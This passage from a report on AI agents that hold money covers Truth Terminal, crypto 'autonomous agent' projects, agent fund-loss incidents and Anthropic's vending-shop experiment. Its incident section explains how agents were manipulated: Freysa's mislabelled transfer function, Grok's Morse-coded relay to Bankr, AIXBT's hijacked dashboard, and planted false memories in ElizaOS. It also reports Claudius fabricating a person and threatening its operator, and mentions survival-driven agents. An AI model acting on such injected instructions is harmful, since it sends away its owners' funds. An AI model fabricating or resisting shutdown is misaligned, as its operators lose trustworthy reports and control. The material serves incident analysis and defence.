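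The $43 million is much more doubtful. It averages $86,000 across 500 coins, many of them obscure. If the wallet has $86,000 worth of a coin whose pool contains only $20,000 on the dollar side, selling it all would bring in about $16,000. If every holding were like that, the $43 million would sell for about $8 million. If each holding were worth as much as the tokens in its pool, as in the first example, the total would sell for $21.5 million, and the $66 million peak for $33 million. The true figure depends on hundreds of pools. Fartcoin had far more buyers than a typical coin in the wallet.

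The people in charge of the wallet evidently knew about this problem. In January 2025 they sold part of the Fartcoin privately, to an anonymous buyer who had to agree not to resell it in a way that would move the market. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reports that Ayrey and the project's financial committee had discussed how to avoid affecting the token's price. They used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, which has since lost most of its value. The same week, someone exchanged $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, according to CoinGape. Many observers linked this trade to Truth Terminal, but the blockchain shows only the addresses, not who owns them.

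### Who held the keys

Lazar writes that many people tried to trick the bot into sending them its money, which was pointless because it "can only act through Ayrey". Ayrey confirmed in October 2024 that he managed the wallet. He promised to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity and to leave the holdings alone until there was a transparent way of making decisions. So Truth Terminal, like GPT-4 in HustleGPT, could only propose payments.

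Later that month, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a fake token, making about $600,000. They did not get into the bot's account or wallets, but the team moved the funds to new wallets as a precaution. The transfer showed that people could move the whole fortune whenever they chose.

By December, moving the funds required approval from Ayrey and other members of a council. This made it harder for one person to steal the money but gave the bot no more control over it. According to CoinGape's summary of an update from Ayrey, he described the council members as highly ethical humans who would serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data.

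In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation that would hold the wallets and intellectual property, with the eventual aim of making the bot an autonomous entity. In October 2025, the BBC described the Truth Collective, the non-profit meant for this purpose, as still planned. Solana Compass notes that the project's wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress. Ayrey now runs the bot through a research lab, Upward Spiral, and the BBC reported that two venture firms and a private backer pay for it.

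### Persuasion or speculation

Some people see Truth Terminal as an early case of an AI gaining resources by persuasion. A billionaire sent the bot money after it posted that it wanted some, and strangers sent it a fortune after it praised a coin. Ayrey told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness", and Lazar calls him the agent's agent. After the Fartcoin sale, Ayrey said the foundation could afford to hire a team and buy graphics chips, which is close to what the bot had originally asked for.

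An AI system does not need a payment tool to attract money. A spending limit restricts what a bot can pay out, but not what people will give it or do for it. The model's text was also a cause of the events, since GOAT would not have existed without the Goatse jokes and the endorsement clearly helped the token's price.

Protos takes the opposite view, that Andreessen invested in a human and that crypto traders fooled themselves with a story Ayrey told well. This view explains more of the fortune, because a person created the coin, traders bought it to make a profit, and other people held the keys throughout. The crash over the spelling mistake suggests that traders valued the belief that an AI wrote the posts more than the posts themselves. The cognitive scientist Fabian Stelzer made a similar point to the BBC, comparing the bot's followers to an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief.

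Luck probably played a large part too. Shortly before GOAT appeared, someone launched a coin in honor of Fi, another AI account on X, and it failed. If a persuasive bot were enough to make a coin valuable, Fi's coin should have done better. People remember Truth Terminal because its coin was one of the few that succeeded, much as readers in 2023 saw screenshots from the HustleGPT ventures that had made money.

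However, Protos goes too far in treating the bot as little more than a character that Ayrey managed. He selected its drafts but did not write them, and he seems to have been surprised by some of them. The grant is also better evidence of persuasion than the memecoin fortune is. Andreessen gave $50,000 with no prospect of a return, about a month after the bot's first post, though he knew the money would go to its developer.

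Neither reading supports the claim that Truth Terminal had money of its own. To test that claim, a developer would have to give up the ability to post or pay in the bot's place. The developers of TEE_HEE, a bot built in response to Truth Terminal, set out to do this. Most of the crypto projects that followed called their agents autonomous without taking that step.

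## Blockchain records: crypto projects that presented their agents as autonomous

After GOAT's price rose sharply, traders looked for the next AI coin, and developers supplied many. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of crypto agents that invest money, started from more than 1,900 projects tagged as AI. These projects are better documented than the HustleGPT ventures because anyone can look up their payments on a blockchain, but people dispute who decided to make those payments.

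### What a ledger can prove

A ledger entry records the time and amount of a payment and proves that someone or something with access to the wallet's key approved it. Anyone can also trace the source of a wallet's funds, which makes it hard to pass off a founder's deposit as sales.

A blockchain record of a payment doesn't show whether an AI agent decided to make it. If a project announces that its agent tipped a fan $5, the model may have read the fan's posts and chosen the amount, but the ledger entry would look the same if a simple script had paid everyone who filled in a form or an employee had sent the money. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* lists this among the limits of its results, because public data alone made it difficult to tell autonomous trading from trading with a person in the loop.

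### ai16z

Shaw Walters, a developer, launched ai16z in October 2024, two weeks after GOAT appeared. The name parodied Andreessen's firm, a16z, and the agent was called Marc AIndreessen. Walters raised the money for ai16z on Daos.fun, a website where people sell tokens to finance trading funds. After a year, holders could exchange their tokens for a share of whatever the fund owned.

According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), the fund had about $1 million in assets, mostly in another of Walters' tokens. After the real Andreessen joked about the project on X, the fund's token briefly reached a market value of $96.6 million, about 97 times the value of the fund's assets.

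The sales page described the fund as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people did the trading, and the project's own documents support this. Token holders were to recommend trades, and the agent would simulate them and raise or lower each person's trust score based on the results. A planning note from the project, later renamed ElizaOS, specified "no actual token custody or trades at first". According to the FAQ, autonomous trading would come only "in the near future". So at launch the agent was designed only to simulate trades and score the people who recommended them, which is less than the lowest level of spending authority.

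None of this hurt the token's price for long. It peaked at about $2.47 on January 2, 2025, for a market value of more than $2.6 billion, and by March the token had lost 92% of that value. Claim Depot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* summarizes the investor's lawsuit that gives these figures. In late 2025 the project replaced its 1.1 billion tokens with 11 billion new ones. The complaint alleges that only 60% of these went to existing holders, so a holder with 1% of the old supply would now own 0.6% of the new one.

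The investor, Gorka Pikabea, sued Walters and his company, Eliza Labs, in a federal court in New York in April 2026. He alleged that they had marketed the fund as AI-managed while insiders controlled it. In August, Walters announced a settlement with a group of holders. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that he called the claim "ridiculous" but wrote that the team could not afford to fight it and had handed over what remained of the treasury. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on whether the claim of autonomy was false, but the handover shows that people could give away everything left in the treasury, at least by 2026.

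The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's total value that month at about $305,000, roughly 0.01% of its peak.

### Luna

Luna is an animated pop singer with about 500,000 followers on TikTok. In October 2024 it became the first agent to launch a token through Virtuals Protocol, a platform where anyone can create an agent and sell shares in it. Virtuals issues a billion tokens for each agent and pairs them with its own coin, VIRTUAL, so demand for any agent's tokens also creates demand for the platform's coin. Income from the agent's work is meant to go into a treasury that periodically buys and destroys the agent's tokens, passing the profits on to the remaining holders. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, noted in an early review that the treasury functions were not yet active and that most users were there to speculate on new launches.

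Within two weeks of the launch, Luna was tipping people in its LUNA token, including users who had put a wallet address in their Twitter profile. It also bought pictures from another agent, STIX, for $1 each, according to Solana Compass' *Luna*, a promotional directory page. If the accounts are right, Luna could pay without someone approving each payment, which Truth Terminal and ai16z could not do at the time. But a few lines of ordinary code can also pay everyone who lists an address.

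It isn't clear who held Luna's key when the tips began. Alchemy's *How Virtuals Built the Infrastructure for AI Agent Economies with Smart Wallets* describes the smart wallets that Virtuals adopted for all its agents. A smart wallet is a program on the blockchain that can check each transfer against a set of rules. These wallets can also issue "session keys", which give users and developers limited permissions. An agent with such a wallet spends within a limit that people set. Alchemy, which sells the wallets, praises their "predefined security parameters", but lists detailed rules for each agent's wallet as something Virtuals looks forward to adding. It also reports 17,000 agents and builders and about 20,000 autonomous transactions, or little more than one transaction each.

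The claims about Luna's income need similar care. Solana Compass reports $1.2 million a month in fan tips, but fans could tip in LUNA, so some of this may be paper value. It also reports that Story Protocol, another crypto project, hired Luna as a social media intern on a salary of $365,000, which is what two posts a day at $500 each would come to over a full year. Story Protocol was at least a paying customer, though hiring a famous AI also brought it good publicity. Luna also had help from a team of a dozen people, including 3D modelers and marketers.

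Around August 2026, CoinGecko's *Luna by Virtuals* valued all LUNA tokens at $2.75 million, down 98.9% from the peak. In one day, $685 worth of LUNA was traded. At that rate, it would take 40 days for the whole market to trade 1% of the supply, which was worth $27,500 on paper.

### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent, built with Walters' ElizaOS software, created a memecoin and used the proceeds to rent its own computing power. If the coin's market value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the coin didn't reach that value in time, the agent was to delete itself. The agents' keys were in trusted hardware. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) covers four months of the project and draws on 17,214 of the first agent's posts, a trace of that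 agent's payments, and interviews with two developers.

The basic cycle worked. The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and 11 more agents followed over the next three generations. By May 18, 2025, only the first agent was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet and a coin worth $1.1 million on paper. The agents' income came from people speculating on the coins rather than from customers in the ordinary sense, so their survival depended mostly on demand for memecoins.

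Hu and Rong describe developers patching the agents, which contradicts Phala's advertising that they "evolve without human intervention". Traders known as snipers watched the wallets that paid for new coins and bought up the supply the moment a coin appeared. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the one the snipers had touched least. Ordinary buyers complained, so a later version abandoned any launch with suspicious early purchases and published a coin's address only once the buying looked natural. Hu and Rong think the later generations would not have survived without these patches. The developers also had a kill switch for every agent, so the agents did not have sole control, even if nobody could read the keys.

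Hu and Rong are more careful about the agents' apparent opinions. Adam and Eve had identical code, but Adam posted that it wanted no human features in its descendants, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to what other users had written to each agent and to randomness in the model's output, not to intent. They are less reliable on background, and repeat the widespread false story that Truth Terminal issued GOAT itself.

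### Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced an agent that would have to earn the money it needs to keep running. In the project's documentation, Wen describes an automaton as an AI agent with "no human operator required" and adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to Christopher's *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026), the agent's software wakes up at set intervals and checks its wallet and tasks. It economizes when the balance is low, and the loop stops when the balance reaches zero. The agent buys servers and access to AI models from Conway Cloud, a service that takes stablecoins and doesn't ask for an account or proof of identity. An automaton is supposed to cover its expenses with its earnings, so it doesn't need a memecoin.

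The agents are less independent than the slogan suggests. Anyone can copy the agent's code, but OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* points out that the service it depends on is closed. Wen also bought servers for Conway Cloud, so the project hosts the agents and could turn them off. Unless an agent's key is in trusted hardware, whoever runs the server could in principle copy the key.

TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that thousands of agents were already running and that some used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. This is evidence that agents spent money, but not that they earned any. Christopher considered it unverified that the service worked at any meaningful scale. A post by Tiphis, in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, is presented as the work of an agent that had covered its own costs on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, or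 about nine and a half days. There is no way to tell from the text whether an agent wrote it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the whole direction, arguing that agents which "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" make oversight harder and that crypto should supply guardrails instead. Christopher was also uneasy about making survival the goal, because some models already take steps to avoid shutdown. But Wen designed the automatons to look for money, so one that does so is working as intended.

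### How much of the payment volume comes from agents

If agents were earning and spending on their own, payment statistics should show it. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, October 2026) reported a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain launched by Coinbase. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days through the x402 protocol, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Ling and colleagues argue that the count does not measure adoption, because inflating it costs almost nothing. A company called a facilitator submits each payment and covers the network fee, so someone with two wallets can add a thousand payments to the total by sending the same dollar back and forth a thousand times.

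Ling and colleagues classified 21.2% of the payments as fictitious and another 63.8% as transfers within a group of linked wallets, which leaves about 15% in neither category. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) notes that the classification doesn't establish intent or rule out a real business that operates off the blockchain.

Even a genuine purchase may come from an ordinary script rather than an agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share of purchases on three blockchains since May 2025. He first removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, then applied a loose test and a strict one. Payers pass the loose test if their payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. To pass the strict test, they must also keep up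 that pattern for months and either use several sellers or appear in a public registry of agents.

| What is counted | Value |
|---|---|
| All x402 payments | $52.7 million |
| Likely commerce | $25.6 million |
| Possibly agents (7.5% of commerce) | $1.9 million |
| Probably agents (0.6% of commerce) | $150,000 |

Both tests rely on guesses about how agents behave. An agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day would fail them, as Hodge acknowledges, and a script with varied purchases could pass. The registry is weak evidence too. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined it on three blockchains and found that only 3%, 4% and 15% of entries had a valid file and a working service. Most of the accounts that rated agents there appeared to belong to groups under common control.

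Levine, who invests in crypto for a16z and is optimistic about the technology, reached a similar conclusion in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. He compared three figures for agent payments over the same 30 days: $24 million in a press report, $3 million on the blockchain, and $1.6 million after an analyst removed circular trades. His stake in the industry makes the low figure more credible. The real purchases he describes are mundane, such as a cent for a web-scraping query.

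### Was the token the product?

The builders have a reasonable case for doing this in public. Outsiders can watch what an agent's wallet does on an open ledger, which they cannot do with a company's bank account. Virtuals argues that shared ownership could pay the developers and data contributors who usually get nothing when an AI product succeeds. Wen argues that building autonomous agents openly is safer than building them behind closed doors. Some of the software was also useful. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* identifies ElizaOS as one of the two dominant frameworks for such agents, and Spore.fun ran on it, although the complaint against ai16z treats the project's code repositories as part of a facade.

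Critics reply that these projects were selling a story about autonomy, a practice Protos called "AI-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. A project that sells a token gains as soon as buyers believe its agent is autonomous, long before anyone can check. Oasis' *The Agentic Web* adds that everyone who deals with an agent on an ordinary server is "effectively at the creator's mercy", though Oasis has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a remedy.

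The financial record mostly supports the critics. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* examined 11 agent treasuries with 925,323 token holders and found that the median return was negative on every platform, while the top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of the gains. The data cover a single market cycle, but the later prices of ai16z and LUNA are consistent with these findings. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of the field, places agents that fund themselves from their own blockchain revenue in one of the categories with the fewest entries. Walters still develops the software, but wrote that he was "never letting a token come close to Eliza again".

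## Incident reports: agents that lost the funds they held

Some agents lost their funds in a single transfer, whereas most people who bought AI tokens lost money gradually as prices fell. The single-transfer losses happened because someone persuaded the agent to pay or took over its controls, or because the agent misunderstood its own balance. Researchers have shown that an attacker can also plant false memories in an agent. Accounts of these losses are useful beyond security because explaining where the money went also requires explaining who or what could send it.

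### Persuasion: Freysa

On November 22, 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa opened a public game. Players paid to send the agent messages, trying to persuade it to use a tool that could transfer the whole prize pool to the sender. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison called the game "a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive". He is usually skeptical of such challenges when the prompt is hidden, but anyone could read Freysa's prompt and source code.

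According to ForkLog, the first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a maximum of $4,500. The price therefore doubled about every 90 messages until it reached the maximum. The pool started at $3,000 and received 70% of the fees, according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*.

The game ended after 482 messages from 195 players. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* puts the prize at $47,316.05 and the last fee at $449.22, while Willison gives about $45,000 and $444.36. By the formula, the fees would total about $53,000 and the pool about $40,000, which is less than either reported prize. Players paid in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and changes in its dollar price may explain part of the difference.

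Freysa had one function for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. The winner, known as p0pular.eth, sent a message that described the approval function as the one for incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa called that function to accept the donation, which released the prize. An instruction never to give away the money would not have helped much, because the model treated the call as receiving money.

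Freysa had refused 481 of 482 requests, or 99.8%. That is a good record for a chatbot, but Freysa held money, and one failure was enough to lose all of it. By the end, paying the message fee made sense for anyone with a better than 1% chance of winning. An attacker who can message an agent for free can accept much lower odds. Freysa's developers had planned for someone to win, but other operators had not planned for a loss, including those of a vending agent that journalists later persuaded to give away its stock.

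### Prompt injection without a game

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any material it has looked up together, as text in one input. Developers can label the parts, but the model can still follow the wrong text. A player who writes to Freysa is attacking directly. In an indirect attack, someone plants the text in a web page or social media post for an agent to read. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send crypto payments. This shows that people are trying the attack, but not how often it succeeds.

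One attack succeeded on May 4, 2026, against a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr, which lets people manage crypto by posting on X, generated the wallet, as it does for each account that interacts with it. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that Grok's X account controlled the wallet entirely and that nobody at xAI administered it. So any reply Grok posted to a stranger could become a payment order.

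The attacker gave the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked Bankr's transfer tools. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker then seems to have asked Grok to decode a Morse code message that contained an instruction to Bankr's bot to send tokens. Grok apparently posted the decoded instruction, and the bot treated it as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a memecoin.

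Grok had answered a puzzle and may not have decided to pay anyone. Bankr's failure was more serious because its software accepted a chatbot's public replies as authorization. The company had known about this problem for over a year. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reported that Bankr stopped its bot from responding to Grok in March 2025, after exchanges between the two had produced 17 tokens, including DRB itself. That block was evidently no longer working in May 2026.

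Estimates of the loss range from BeInCrypto's $150,000 to about $200,000 in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr said it had recovered about 80% of the funds. According to TodayOnChain, a group called the DRB Task Force disputed this account, saying the offer to return the money came only after the community obtained the attacker's personal details. Bankr has since switched off actions triggered by replies on X.

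### Compromised controls: AIXBT

AIXBT is a bot that posts commentary on the crypto market. At 2:00 a.m. UTC on March 18, 2025, an attacker got into the dashboard its operators used and queued two prompts to make the agent transfer funds from its wallet. The AI Incident Database lists the loss as 55.5 ether, or about $106,200. The operators then paused the dashboard and moved the keys, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025).

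The attacker's instructions arrived through the channel that the operators themselves used, so the attacker did not need to outwit the model. An agent that refused those instructions would also have refused its owners. The Block's summary says that the attacker used "malicious prompting", which makes the theft sound more like Freysa's defeat than it was. Better protection for the login might have prevented the theft, but training a model to resist persuasion does not prevent this kind of attack.

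The attack showed that anyone who could log in to the dashboard of AIXBT, which The Block called "supposedly autonomous", could direct the agent's money. Its operators had therefore been able to do so all along, whether or not they ever did.

### Planted memories: the ElizaOS study

Many agents keep a record of past conversations and consult it before acting. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when an attacker adds to that record. The paper divides an agent's input into four parts: the user's prompt, outside data, fixed knowledge and the history of earlier interactions. A false memory changes the history, rather than the prompt or outside data as ordinary prompt injection does, so it can affect requests that other people make days later.

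Researchers began with a working agent built on ElizaOS, software from the ai16z project. They gave it a wallet and an X account, and one of them replied to it on X with a request for 0.001 ether. The agent paid, first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS hides the private key from the model, which prevents the model from revealing the key, but the model can still send the software a bad payment to sign.

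Marking text from X as untrusted data stopped this simple attack but not attacks that used false memories. ElizaOS stored conversations from every user and platform in one shared database, and the researchers planted a false instruction there through the chat service Discord. When someone later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, it sent the test money to the researchers' address instead of the one requested.

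Patlan and colleagues measured the problem by building simulated crypto tasks, such as trading tokens or voting on a proposal. They tested four models on 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, placing the same malicious instructions either in material the agent looked up or in its memory. The stronger models were better at resisting instructions in material they looked up, and these attacks almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. False memories still worked 55.1% of the time on the most advanced model they tested.

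Prompt warnings, including an instruction to ask the user before any payment, were much less effective against false memories. In some of these memories, the user had already approved the action, so the agent had an apparent reason not to ask.

The researchers further trained a smaller open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added, together with 3,000 ordinary tasks. In 121 attacks on simpler, one-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% (103 attacks) to 1.7% (2 attacks). The model also became slightly better at the same tasks when it wasn't under attack.

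These percentages measure how often attacks succeed once an attacker has reached the memory, not how hard it is to get there, because the simulated attacks put the false memory straight into the model's input. The trained model's training examples also resembled these attacks, and an attacker who knew about the training would try something different. Even at a 1.7% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰).

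The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better, but the weakness has lasted. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in ten days that July, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Error: Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to ForkLog (2026), its task was to turn this into $1 million, though Pash says he told it to be itself and have fun. Strangers soon created a memecoin, LOBSTAR, gave the agent 5% of the supply and arranged for it to receive trading fees. The agent made a habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it, with a rude remark, to people who begged for money on X.

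On February 22, a user known as treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, or about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, more than 52 million tokens.

Pash suspected a prompt injection at first. Writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, he traced the mistake to a crash instead:

1. The agent produced a tool call with a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected every request that included the conversation.
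2. The agent's software, OpenClaw, normally prompts the model to save important facts to files before it shortens a long conversation. This conversation crashed before reaching that point, so nothing was saved.
3. Pash started a new session. The agent still had its files on personality and tools, but none of them mentioned the gift of 5% of the supply.
4. Pash told it to read its old conversations. From these it recovered the habit of tipping beggars, but not the fact that it already held a large number of tokens.
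5. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It saw 52 million tokens, took them all for the new purchase and sent them.

ForkLog reports another theory, from a user on X, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number returned by the software and sent 52.439 million. This kind of programming mistake is common, and 52,439 tokens were worth roughly the intended amount. But the theory doesn't explain why a number that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 matched the agent's entire holding. Pash's explanation does, so it is more likely, although he had the most to gain from a story about an honest accident.

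#### What the tokens were worth

The agent's own post about the mistake called the gift "a quarter million dollars". Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, also values it at roughly $250,000 at the time of the transfer. The price then rose because the story attracted buyers, and ForkLog valued the same tokens at $440,000 when it published its report. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* also gives a lower value at the transfer and a higher one later. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, but the agent's post suggests this was a later price.

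These are all paper values. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and reportedly got only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers. If he sold to a single trading pool under the constant-product rule, the pool would have held about $48,000 before the sale, assuming the tokens were worth $250,000 on paper, or about $44,000 if they were worth $441,000. With either pool size, nobody could have sold the tokens for $250,000 that afternoon.

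Pash had not paid for most of these tokens, and the mistake made his agent more famous. SolanaFloor reports $42 million in LOBSTAR trading within 24 hours and a wallet worth over $300,000 by the end of the weekend because of fees and renewed interest. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The profit is a reason for suspicion but isn't evidence of a plan, and Pash's retrospective includes unflattering details, such as his use of an outdated version of OpenClaw.

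An agent can also lose money by trading badly, without a crash or an attacker. ForkLog mentions that Kevin Xu, who runs a company called Alpha AI, gave an agent a portfolio and told it to make $1 million. The agent tried 25 strategies, wrote more than 3,000 reports and lost everything.

### Why the money rarely comes back

No bank can reverse a blockchain transfer, so the victim depends on the recipient to send the money back. One recipient, treasure David, had sold his tokens before most people heard of the mistake. Funds were recovered for Grok's wallet by negotiating with the attacker, which depends on identifying the attacker or offering a good enough deal.

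Chloe (2026) lists irreversible payments among the weaknesses that the Lobstar case exposed, along with social engineering and fragile memory. Irreversibility makes the other two much more damaging. If an assistant forgets a fact while drafting an email, its user can correct the mistake, but money sent because an agent forgot a fact about its wallet may be impossible to recover. The checks therefore have to come before the payment.

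### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce spending caps and lists of permitted recipients (allow-lists) on every payment, whatever the model outputs. It can also hold a payment for a set time so that a person can cancel it.

The table shows how each of these would have affected the losses, assuming that neither the agent nor the attacker could change the rule.

| Case | Daily cap of $500 | Allow-list | Delay of 24 hours |
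|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | Cuts the loss to $500 | Stops it, but also ends the game | Lets the developers cancel |
| Grok's wallet | Cuts the loss to $500 | Stops it | Lets Bankr cancel if someone is watching |
| AIXBT | Cuts the loss to $500 | Stops it | Gives the operators time to notice the intrusion |
| ElizaOS test | Does nothing, because the payment was tiny | Stops it | Helps only if someone checks the recipient's address |
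| Lobstar Wilde | Stops it, because the transfer was far too large | Stops it, along with every tip to a stranger | Lets Pash cancel |

A spending cap looks like the best single choice for most of these agents. It would have let Lobstar Wilde keep tipping people who begged for money, and it requires no judgment about who deserves the money. The cap has to apply to the day's total as well as to each payment, or an attacker could repeatedly request the maximum amount. With a daily cap of $500, the thief who took $106,200 from AIXBT would have needed about seven months to take that much.

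Who can change the cap matters most in the AIXBT case. If the operators could raise it from the same dashboard, the attacker could have too. A cap set in the wallet itself, with a separate key for changing it, would have prevented the attacker from raising it that way.

Patlan and colleagues are less enthusiastic about outside limits. An allow-list inconveniences users who often pay new addresses, and attackers may find a way to edit it or trick its owner into editing it. Asking a person to confirm payments by phone or email defeats the purpose of automation, so they would use it only as a last resort. They prefer to train models to handle money with the care of a professional auditor.

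These objections are fair for an agent that trades all day with strangers, but weaker for large payments, which are rare enough for a person to check. A person who had to confirm only transfers above $1,000 would have been asked about Lobstar Wilde's large transfer but not its ordinary tips. Better training and outside limits also work well together, since training makes failures less frequent and a cap limits the loss from each one.

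### Losses that nobody reports

The true rate of such failures is unknown, partly because some losses go unreported. Most published cases involve agents with a large audience on X and a publicly visible wallet, so their operators could hardly have kept the losses quiet. Someone whose private assistant sends $300 to the wrong address may tell nobody, and a company that loses customers' money this way has good reason to settle privately.

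Even large thefts can be poorly documented, as with the six-figure theft involving AIXBT, whose entry in the AI Incident Database is based on a single report. But some kinds of accident may get more publicity than they deserve, because owners of memecoins can profit from a dramatic loss.

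## Field experiments in offices: the AI-run vending machines

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened a small shop to see how well an AI agent could run it. The experiment, Project Vend, began with a fridge in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety by having agents run businesses. Anthropic published the failures along with the successes, whereas the operators of crypto agents usually admitted a loss only after the public had seen it. The agent, called Claudius, lost about a fifth of its money in the spring. By December, with newer models and better tools, it rarely had a loss-making week. But people still bought its stock for it, and journalists who tested the agent that autumn got nearly everything for free.

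### Phase one: selling below cost

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour for physical work.

Claudius could search the web, set prices on the self-checkout iPad and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat app. It kept notes on its finances because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Its tool for emailing wholesalers couldn't send real email. The messages went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

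The shop ran from March 13 to April 17, 2025, and its net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to around $770, according to Sherry in *An AI Ran a Vending Machine for a Month*. Euronews (2025) puts the final figure at just under $800. Anthropic published the result as a chart, so the two outlets may have read it differently.

Most of the loss seems to have come from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for a cube of the very dense metal, and soon many others wanted one. Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost, then bought a large batch of cubes for more than it was charging. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article, that cube sales on a single day in April cut the shop's net worth by 17%. If the shop was worth $950 that morning, it lost about $160 that day, out of a total loss of $200 to $230 for the whole period.

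Claudius lost money more steadily through discounts. Customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and other customers then used them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. A discount of that size causes a loss on any product priced less than a third above cost. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

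Claudius also missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

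Claudius did some parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and set up a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. It also refused requests for harmful goods.

Anthropic reports that Claudius, for a time, told customers to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist. Lewis-Kraus writes instead that the agent made payments to the invented account. Anthropic's version is more likely, because the shop collected money through Venmo and the agent's listed tools did not include one for making payments.

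### The blue blazer

On March 31, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs. Nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also wrote that it had signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

The next morning, Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, also invented, where it learned that someone had modified it as an April Fools' joke to believe it was a person. It gave employees this explanation and went back to selling snacks.

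Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but it notes that the setup had misled Claudius in some ways, for instance by telling it that its Slack messages were emails. The shop lost little from the episode, partly because the agent could not reach any outside company. An agent with working email could have dropped a real supplier because of a conversation that never took place.

### Phase two: costs the agent could see

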